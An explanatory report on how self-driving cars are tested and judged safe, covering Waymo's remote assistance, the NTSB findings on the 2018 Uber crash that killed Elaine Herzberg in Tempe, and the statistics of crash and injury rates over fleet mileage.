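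Engineers can stage dangerous situations on closed courses with a real car, whose tyres, brakes and sensors may not perform as the simulation assumes. Waymo had run more than 20,000 such tests by 2017. Supervised driving on public roads then exposes the car to situations nobody planned. When engineers find a new one, they can add it to the simulation and check that later versions of the software handle it.

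Before the safety operator leaves, the car also needs a way to handle equipment failures. Waymo fitted its cars with backup steering, braking, power and computing that could bring them to a safe stop. The first driverless tests took place in Chandler, according to *Google’s Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service* (Korosec, 2017).

Companies often carry their own employees next, because employees can report problems and know that they are riding in a test. In Phoenix, Waymo also gave driverless rides, from the summer of 2019, to a few hundred selected members of the public who had signed non-disclosure agreements, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. In 2020, before Waymo opened the service to everyone, these made up only 5 to 10% of its rides. The agreements let the company find faults before customers could publicise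 them, but left outsiders to rely mostly on Waymo's own account.

California's rules now set a similar order. A company must test with a safety operator, then without one, and only then apply to run a commercial service. It has to drive at least 50,000 miles in each stage of testing, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and submit a structured argument, called a safety case, that its vehicles and operations are safe. As the table shows, a company would probably not encounter a once-in-a-million-miles hazard in 50,000 miles, so its safety case has to rest largely on other evidence.

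### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance staff still help the cars after the driver has gone. Waymo's system sends each question from a car to a worker with the right training, from a pool that serves the whole fleet. Some questions are as simple as whether a passenger has left the car. An answer normally takes seconds, and the car keeps driving or waits in the meantime. It can also reject the advice. The worker may next help a car in another city.

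Much of what is public about this work comes from seven companies' replies to an inquiry that Senator Edward Markey began in February 2026. If nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla acknowledges that its staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo's staff cannot do this, but the company has a tool for telling a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, which it had used only in training when it replied.

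Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of its remote workforce was in the Philippines, while a team in the United States handled collisions and calls with the police. There was one worker on duty for every 43 cars, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. So few workers could not have driven all the cars continuously, but they could have helped often. If each question took 30 seconds of a worker's time, 70 workers could answer 8,400 an hour, or about three and a half for every paid ride.

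All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo replied that the rate is a trade secret and reveals little about performance, because the cars resolve the vast majority of questions before anyone answers. Waymo also reports that requests per mile have fallen over time. Both claims may be true, but nobody outside the company can check them without the figures. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has tracked self-driving forecasts for years, wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* that he considers the rate of human intervention the key measure of whether Waymo and Zoox will succeed.

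The secrecy adds to a dispute over whether the cars are "fully autonomous", as Waymo describes them. Waymo wrote in *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) that no human was controlling its Phoenix cars, either from inside or remotely. SAE's definitions support the term, since they let a Level 4 car receive advice as long as it does the driving. Markey's office counters that cars which often need human guidance still rely heavily on people. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that every robotaxi has remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its assistants are acceptably safe together.

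Koopman's question is more useful than the argument over the label because the importance of the human depends on the situation. When the girl stepped out in Santa Monica, the car had to brake by itself, because even a two-second wait for an answer would have been too long. In a slower and more confusing scene, a worker's answer can determine what the car does. The NTSB found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it has a harder time checking an answer about a scene it could not interpret.

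Crash rates from driverless operation already include the effects of remote workers' advice, good and bad, so they measure the safety of the cars and workers together, which is what Koopman asks about. They are less reliable for predicting what would happen if a company added cars much faster than staff, or if a power cut turned off a city's traffic lights and hundreds of cars needed help at once.

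## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, which was still in development. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was behind the wheel.

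Most of the public evidence comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave the investigators the car's sensor data, its planned movements and video of the operator, so they could reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in unusual detail. The investigators found faults in the software, Uber's management of its tests and Arizona's oversight. They also found that the operator was not watching the road.

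### Detected but not recognised

Herzberg was crossing from the median, from the car's left to its right. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The table shows how the software classified her from then on and the path it predicted for her.

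| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
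| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and past movement. The class supplied a likely goal, so the software predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. But whenever the classification changed, the software treated the object as new and discarded its earlier positions. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary.

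Each new classification therefore erased the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software used the goal assigned to that classification and predicted that she would move along the left lane, next to the car's own. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it classified her as stationary and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking.

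The software also had no goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the pedestrian's crossing from her measured movement, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers.

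Herzberg's path was fairly easy to predict from her positions alone. She was about 10 feet from the median when the radar detected her, and 1.7 seconds later she was just entering the left lane. Assuming she continued in a straight line at the same speed, a rough calculation from the lane widths would have put her in the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before the impact, which is when she entered it.

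After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber's engineers knew this crash well, so the result is good evidence that they had fixed these faults, but weak evidence about how the new software would handle other unusual situations.

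### A second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that the car was about to hit something. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking of more than 7 m/s² (metres per second each second), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² in each second. Engineers call the second of these a jerk limit. In an emergency, the system followed a set procedure:

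1. It held back emergency braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. In that time the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The car did not alert her.
2. If the hazard was still there, and braking within both limits would prevent a collision, the car braked up to those limits.
3. If braking within the limits would not prevent a collision, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. It did not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

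Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The worry was reasonable, since other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although the NTSB does not say how many of those crashes followed unnecessary braking. The two limits would also have made a mistaken stop less violent. Police tests at the site measured average braking of about 9 m/s², so the car could brake harder than 7 m/s².

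According to Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Uber assumed that the operator would step in, so it did not program the car to brake when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Uber also expected her to notice the emergency without an alert. The first alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

The procedure made it very unlikely that the car would brake hard for a person who stayed in its way. By definition, an emergency required more braking than the limits allowed, and at 43 mph the car moved 19 metres closer during the one-second wait. Unless the person moved or the software had been mistaken about the hazard, the car would still be unable to stop within the limits after that second, so it would not brake hard.

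The recorded speeds make it possible to estimate what braking at 1.2 seconds would have achieved. The car was then doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres a second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at a constant rate a over that distance d, its speed on arrival would have been

u = √(v² − 2ad).

At 7 m/s², this gives about 18 mph. With the jerk limit, braking would have taken more than a second to reach 7 m/s², and the car would have reached Herzberg first. The estimates in the table assume no other delay. Those with a jerk limit also allow for the car already slowing gently, at about 1 m/s², for a planned right turn.

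| Braking from 1.2 seconds before the impact | Estimated impact speed |
|---|---|
| None beyond the gentle slowing, as happened | 39 mph (recorded) |
| Up to 7 m/s², with Uber's jerk limit | 31 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², with the looser jerk limit Uber adopted later | 22 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | stops about 1.5 metres short |

Even braking within Uber's limits might have saved her life, because a pedestrian hit at 31 mph is much less likely to die than one hit at 39 mph. Without the jerk limit, the car might have missed her. Macrae reports that police calculated she needed another 2.1 feet to get clear. With immediate braking at 7 m/s², the car would have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, and at her pace of 5 or 6 feet a second she would have walked slightly more than 2 feet in that time.

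Uber could use this design only because a person was behind the wheel. A car with no human driver has to do its own emergency braking, so the crash is poor evidence of how later driverless cars respond once they detect a hazard. The classification failure is more relevant, because other systems also use an object's class to predict its movement. But one failure in a 2018 prototype cannot show how often the same failure occurs in today's cars.

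### The safeguards Uber removed

Any developer testing unfinished software has to expect serious failures. Robohub's *almost every thing that went wrong in the uber fatality* recalls that test cars from even the best early teams would suddenly start to drive off the road. It describes the safety driver as the main protection against such failures and adds that developers can now also use simpler automatic systems, such as collision warnings. Volvo had equipped Uber's car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but both were off whenever Uber's system was driving.

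Uber and Volvo had technical reasons for this. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the car's brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber solved these problems only after the crash. By the time it resumed testing nine months later, it had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority.

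Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 of the variations, this slowed the car enough for her to get past, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and its pedestrian braking was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's actual speed. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got similar results with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

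The collision warning alone might have prevented the crash. In Volvo's simulation, it sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. If Vasquez had looked up and braked fully within about 1.3 seconds of hearing it, the car could have stopped in time.

Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet for the recording and gave both jobs to the operator in the driver's seat, which let it run more cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the recording, but noted that the remaining operator had more to do and now sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. She also had no colleague beside her to spot a hazard or remind her to watch.

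A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car, but it dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Her record was clean, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

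### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency to pay less attention when supervising a system that seldom fails. The NTSB cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes, simulated industrial plants and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at noticing a failure when failures are rare. This is a problem for companies testing self-driving cars, because operators have less reason to watch as the software improves, but the remaining failures can still kill someone.

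Vasquez had driven the 11-mile test circuit more than 70 times with the system in control, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The camera shows that she looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving that night, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg one lap later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted about 5 seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

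Three accounts differ on what Vasquez was doing, but in all three she was looking away from the road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Police said she had been watching *The Voice*, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe*. Vasquez told investigators she had been using the tablet, but according to its log, she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Marc Green, a critic of the investigation, reports in *Death By Uber 4* that she has also said she was checking work messages on Slack.

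The safety driver responded quickly when prompted. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alarm signaled that the system was about to stop driving, and she took control three seconds later. As the car approached Herzberg, she would have had to notice the danger without a prompt, which people do badly.

Complacency may not be the whole explanation. The stream began at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car entered public roads, so Vasquez had not simply become bored during that drive. Months of uneventful circuits may have convinced her that it was safe, or she may have been someone who would have used her phone anyway. But supervisors caught the 18 operators despite checking infrequently, which suggests that the problem was not confined to her.

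The safety of supervised testing depends on the operator's attention, which training and a ban on phones do not guarantee. The same problem affects Level 2 cars, whose drivers supervise them without an employer watching. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation helped cause crashes in Level 2 cars in Florida in 2016 and California in January 2018. The Tempe crash reveals little about the safety of driverless taxi services, because their cars have no supervisor on board to become complacent and their remote assistance staff answer questions instead of watching one car for hours.

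### Uber's management and Arizona's rules

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible solely for the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations managed those risks alongside other duties and had no experience in safety management. The unit required drug tests but seldom carried them out. It did not test Vasquez when it hired her or after the crash. A police expert who examined her at the scene found no reason to suspect drugs or alcohol.

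The NTSB attributed these failings to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation deals with risk. Macrae, who analysed 48 official, company and press reports on the crash, adds that Uber could put new software on public roads before the software had passed a defined set of track tests. Vasquez and her colleagues had no power to halt testing if they saw a danger. The press also reported that operators felt under pressure to drive as many miles as possible.

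The lack of a proper risk assessment mattered because the danger of each of Uber's decisions depended on the others. Suppressing the brakes for a second is less dangerous if an alert operator is ready to use them, and having only one operator is less dangerous if Volvo's emergency braking is on or a supervisor checks that she is watching. Uber had some reason for most of these decisions, but together they left Vasquez as almost the only protection against a software mistake. Someone responsible for the safety of the whole operation could have asked what would happen if the software misclassified a pedestrian while the operator was looking down.

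In 2015, Arizona's governor issued an executive order allowing automated vehicles on public roads without requiring companies to apply for permission to test them. Uber moved test cars there from California, which had revoked the company's permission to test after it flouted the state's rules. In December 2016, the governor announced that Arizona welcomed the cars "with open arms and wide open roads", according to a University of York course on FutureLearn. Uber had already been testing in Arizona for several months without the public knowing.

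An Arizona order issued on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash, required companies to give the state a written statement about cars with nobody inside. Uber did not have to submit one because its cars always carried an operator. Arizona thus treated the operator as a sufficient safeguard, much as Uber did, and required no evidence that operators were paying attention. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other companies could still test in Arizona the way Uber had.

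The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for preventing crashes and dealing with inattentive operators. It also recommended that the state have experts review each application. It asked NHTSA to require test companies to submit safety reports, and to assess those reports. At the time the reports were voluntary, and only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California.

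### The dispute over cause

The NTSB's three board members voted unanimously that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone was distracting her. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from its safety culture. They also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Some later accounts confuse the contributing factors with the probable cause. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), for example, says the NTSB found that Uber's safety culture was the most likely cause.

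The chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised the company's role more than the formal finding did. According to Insurance Journal, he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first. In *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), IndustryWeek reported that he also described the behaviour of both the software and the operator as symptoms of the ineffective safety culture.

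Green argues that the NTSB put the causes in the wrong order. The board explained in its own report that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines and that Uber had done too little about this, so he finds it astonishing that it listed the person doing the monitoring first. He would give most weight to whoever had the most time and knowledge to prevent the crash, and Uber had months and large resources while Vasquez had a few seconds. By the same test, he considers Herzberg's decision to cross a major cause too, since she could have waited for a gap in the traffic.

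Green suspects that the board chose a failure because it was close in time to the crash, as NHTSA's investigators did when they assigned "critical reasons" to drivers in 94% of the crashes they surveyed. If so, the board was inconsistent, because the software also failed in the last few seconds and Herzberg was still crossing when the car hit her. Jennifer Homendy, one of the three members who voted for the finding, later criticised the use of the 94% figure. Bruce Landsberg, another of the three, wrote in a separate statement that more than 90% of crashes are typically related to driver error.

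Part of the disagreement is factual. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, when it was 74 metres away and Herzberg was entering the left lane. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment would have stopped in time, which seems cautious. A car braking fully from 44 mph stops in about 21 metres, so a driver could have waited roughly 2.7 seconds.

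Green doubts that most drivers would have seen Herzberg soon enough. She wore dark clothes, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and she was crossing where drivers would not expect anyone. When police tested visibility, an officer saw a colleague in similar clothing from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew somebody would be there. The car's video first shows her about 2 seconds before the impact, although investigators who visited at night found that a person could see much more than the camera recorded.

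Green is probably right that some attentive drivers would have hit Herzberg, but he goes too far in concluding that Vasquez's looking away made no difference. Herzberg was about 2 feet from safety, and even a driver who started braking hard only 1.5 seconds before the impact could have stopped, or slowed enough for her to get clear.

Other researchers have tried to avoid choosing a single cause. In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton and Salmon set out the organisations whose decisions could have created the conditions for the crash, and use this to recommend changes across the system. Such an analysis can include the road. The median had a decorative X-shaped brick surface that looked like a footpath leading to where Herzberg crossed, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet away. Tempe replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

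The critics' order is more useful for preventing another crash. Dismissing one operator would have left more than 250 others in Tempe doing the same job under the same conditions, whereas turning on Volvo's braking or restoring the second operator would have made every car safer. Vasquez was still responsible for her own conduct, since she knew that Uber prohibited phones. The courts dealt only with her responsibility, not with what Uber should have changed.

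### The prosecution and the end of Uber's programme

Arizona prosecutors announced in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. *What's my role?* (Ryan, 2024) notes that the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the only party to face charges, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that a second person in the car could have handled the Slack messages while she watched the road.

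Uber had stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. It resumed them on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited each operator to four hours a shift in the driver's seat and let any employee ask for testing to stop.

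Uber also removed action suppression, quadrupled the jerk limit and programmed the car to brake even when it could not avoid a collision. It had suppressed the brakes because of false alarms, and it reported no increase in them after these changes. However, it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so the result does not show that it could safely have made the same changes on North Mill Avenue.

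Uber set up a separate safety department under a newly hired specialist. In 2019 the company expected to need another four or five years to put a full safety management system in place, with formal procedures for finding risks and checking that its precautions worked. In December 2020, before that time was up, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, which now operates driverless trucks.

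## How many miles it takes to show that a driver is safe

Americans drive about 91 million miles for every road death. A self-driving fleet that has covered 10 million miles without killing anyone has therefore shown little about its safety, because ordinary human drivers would do the same over that distance nine times out of ten. The distance a fleet needs depends mainly on how rare the event being measured is and how large an improvement the company wants to prove.

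### The rule of three

Suppose a car has a small chance p of a fatal crash in any one mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is μ, the chance of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ)/k!

With k = 0, this is e^(−μ), the same result as before.

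Now suppose that a fleet has driven n miles with no fatal crash. Nobody knows its true rate λ, but a high rate would make such a record unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any rate at which the record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives this test satisfies

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a fatal crash could still have a true rate of up to 3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. This means that a fleet with a higher rate would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the fleet's true rate is below 3 per 100 million.

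*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The death rate for human driving in the United States was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in the previous six years.

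Measuring a fleet's death rate, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, requires some deaths to count. The 95% margin of error on a count of x deaths is roughly 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count, so measuring the rate to within 20% takes 96 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

Proving a modest improvement takes even longer. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's lower one, the RAND formula for the miles needed is

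n = λ₁[(1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁)]².

The 1.645 limits the chance of detecting an improvement that isn't real to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that is. For a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one, the formula gives 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the 100 test cars. For a 5% improvement, it gives 215 billion miles. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the improvement multiplies the miles by about four.

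Even these figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as fixed and known. The rate fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design, so a fleet that needs decades to show it is safe may have to be compared with a lower human rate by then.

"Driving to Safety" concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving them before release. Waymo has instead built up most of its driverless miles while running a taxi service. At 4 million miles a week, its fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, but would need more than 50 years to cover 11 billion.

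### Fatal crashes in 271 million miles

The RAND figures count deaths, but a company's record counts how many of its vehicles were in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, there is one death but two vehicles in a fatal crash. Waymo notes that the 5.9 million crashes American police recorded in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles. Comparing a fleet's rate of vehicles in fatal crashes with the national death rate therefore makes the fleet look worse than it is.

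Teoh and colleagues at IIHS provide a better comparison. They found that human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. Their count covers the areas and years in which Waymo ran its driverless service, up to the end of 2024, and leaves out freeways. Waymo had driven about 50 million miles without being involved in a fatal crash. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would average 1.1 involvements over that distance, and would have a one in three chance (e^(−1.1)) of having none.

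By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271 million miles, and the expected number at the same human rate had risen to six. Federal reports list two fatal crashes in those miles. NHTSA's *Report 30270-9724* covers one in San Francisco in January 2025, and *Report 30270-11713* covers one in Tempe that September. In both crashes, another vehicle hit an empty Waymo from behind.

Waymo's figures suggest that the count of fatal crashes is nearly complete. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark, a reduction of 95%. This implies that its cars were in three such crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. The count could therefore be missing at most one fatal crash, apart from any that happened on a freeway, did not involve contact with the Waymo, or are cases for which Waymo still lacks the police report.

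| Fatal crashes in 271 million miles | Chance of that many or fewer at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 29% |

Waymo's cars have been in two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, a third of the human rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it. This suggests that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but does not rule out that they are no better. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. As the table shows, one more fatal crash would weaken the evidence considerably. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reported another death in August, after the June cut-off and outside the five areas that Waymo's mileage covers.

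A fair comparison that leaves out crashes in which somebody else hit the Waymo must also leave out human drivers who were hit by somebody else. If those drivers made up half of the 4,895, the expected number for Waymo would fall from six to three, and its actual count from two to zero. The chance of a count of zero would be 5%, so the conclusion would hardly change.

The choice of roads matters more. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged serious enough to report to the police were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. These are shares of crashes rather than miles, but they suggest Waymo did more of its driving than humans did on slow streets, where crashes are less likely to kill. If human drivers on Waymo's mix of streets were involved in 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles instead of 2.2, the expected number over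 Waymo's miles would be four, and the chance of two or fewer would be 23%.

The safer the cars are, the fewer miles it takes to show that they are an improvement. If Waymo's true rate is 80% below 2.2, an exact Poisson calculation shows that the fleet has a good chance of proving an improvement within about 290 million miles, close to what it has driven so far. If the true rate is only 50% below 2.2, the fleet needs about 880 million miles for the same chance.

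### Why injuries give an answer sooner

Crashes injure people far more often than they kill them, so it takes far fewer miles to establish a fleet's injury rate than its death rate. The table applies the rule of three and the RAND formula to human drivers' crash rates, taken from IIHS for fatal crashes and from Waymo for the others.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles with none to show the fleet is no worse | Miles to show a 20% improvement | Time for those miles at 4 million a week |
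|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash | 0.022 | 136 million | 5.6 billion | 27 years |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 590 million | 2.8 years |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 77 million | 19 weeks |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 33 million | 8 weeks |

Waymo's cars have already driven enough miles to show that their injury rate is well below that of human drivers. Using this result to estimate deaths requires assuming that automation reduces fatal crashes by about the same proportion as injuries. This would be true if the remaining crashes were, on average, as severe as those of human drivers, but not if automation prevented many minor collisions and few of the most violent ones. Waymo groups serious injuries with deaths partly because a technology that turned injuries into deaths would look safe if only injuries were counted.

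Waymo's few severe crashes are weak evidence against the assumption that deaths fall by the same percentage as serious crashes. At the human benchmark rates, Waymo's distance would have produced about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, of which six, or about one in ten, would have been fatal. Waymo appears to have had three such crashes, of which at least two were fatal. If one in ten were the right proportion for Waymo too, the chance of two or more fatal crashes out of three would be about 3%. This may be coincidence, since three crashes are very few and the two benchmarks come from different methods. But a plausible explanation is that a careful automated driver avoids the crashes it can influence, and the remaining ones include cases in which someone else arrives at extreme speed. A 95% reduction in serious crashes is therefore not good evidence of a 95% reduction in deaths.

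### New software, new roads and other companies

The Poisson calculation assumes a steady rate, but a company keeps changing its software. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, considers how an insurer should set prices when each release suddenly changes the risk. Human drivers as a group change only gradually, so last year's claims are a reasonable guide to next year's, but a software update can quickly change every car in a fleet.

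Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, as researchers have often done when studying other safety technology. It argues that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the total by release would leave too few miles for reliable comparisons. Recent miles do dominate, with more than a third of the 271 million dating from the first half of 2026. But a pooled average could hide one bad release among several good ones.

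Suppose the whole fleet uses a new release for eight weeks and drives 32 million miles. At the human rate, the fleet would have 0.7 fatal crashes on average, and a 49% chance of having none. Even a release twice as deadly as human drivers would have a 24% chance of having none. Injury crashes would reveal a problem much faster. At Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the fleet would have about 21 in those eight weeks, and with a release that doubled the rate it would have about 43. Chance alone would almost never produce a rise that large.

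Moving to new places causes a similar problem. When actuaries have little data on a city, they combine its own crash rate with the average for other cities. The weight they give to the city's own rate is

Z = w/(w + K),

where w is the amount of driving there and K is larger when random variation is large compared with the real differences between cities. Jang applied a version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes, most of them probably minor, over 116 million miles in four cities. The weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even the city with the most informative record got less than half of its estimate from its own crashes. Jang also trained a model to judge which cities have similar roads and traffic, so that a new city could borrow more from those it resembles. By his calculation, a company would need to operate in about 12 cities before the benefit of this became detectable.

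The method works only if the old and new places are similar enough. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them. The AI Incident Database lists reports that Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones at full speed, after which the company restricted freeway driving and recalled 3,871 systems. Waymo could not have tested for that fault in its many millions of miles on city streets.

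One company's miles also cannot show that another company's cars are safe, because each company has its own sensors, software and rules for when to stop. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to companies other than Waymo. If a new company's driverless cars had fatal crashes at the human rate, they would still have a 98% chance of driving 1 million miles without one, so a clean record over that distance would be almost no evidence about deaths. Companies other than Waymo publish few or no mileage figures, and without them outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate.

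### Evidence that needs fewer miles

Kalra and Paddock recommended adding other methods to road testing, including simulation and tests of particular scenarios, but expected some uncertainty to remain. In a scenario test, engineers can create the scenario instead of waiting for it to happen. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once every 50,000 miles, and a company wants to show that its car hits the child in fewer than one case in 1,000. By the rule of three, it needs 3,000 trials without a collision. Those trials would take 150 million miles on the road, but a simulator can run them quickly.

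The overall crash rate is calculated by multiplying how often each scenario arises by the chance that the car crashes in it, then adding the results. This method is weak because engineers have to estimate how often each scenario arises, and any scenario they leave out adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. The simulations must also vary in ways that matter on the road, because 3,000 nearly identical ones provide far less evidence than 3,000 varied ones.

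Insurance claims come from real driving, and they are more common than deaths. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million miles, according to Jang. Those rates are 88% and 92% lower than the rates for human drivers in the same areas. Human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims over that distance, so the difference is convincing even though two is a small number. Compared with people driving recent models, the rates were still 86% and 90% lower, which suggests that newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

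A liability claim requires somebody to hold the driver or company responsible, so claim counts leave out some crashes. Some injury claims take years to settle. A claim for a sore neck counts the same as one for a death. Insurers seldom release their data, so it is hard for outsiders to repeat the analysis.

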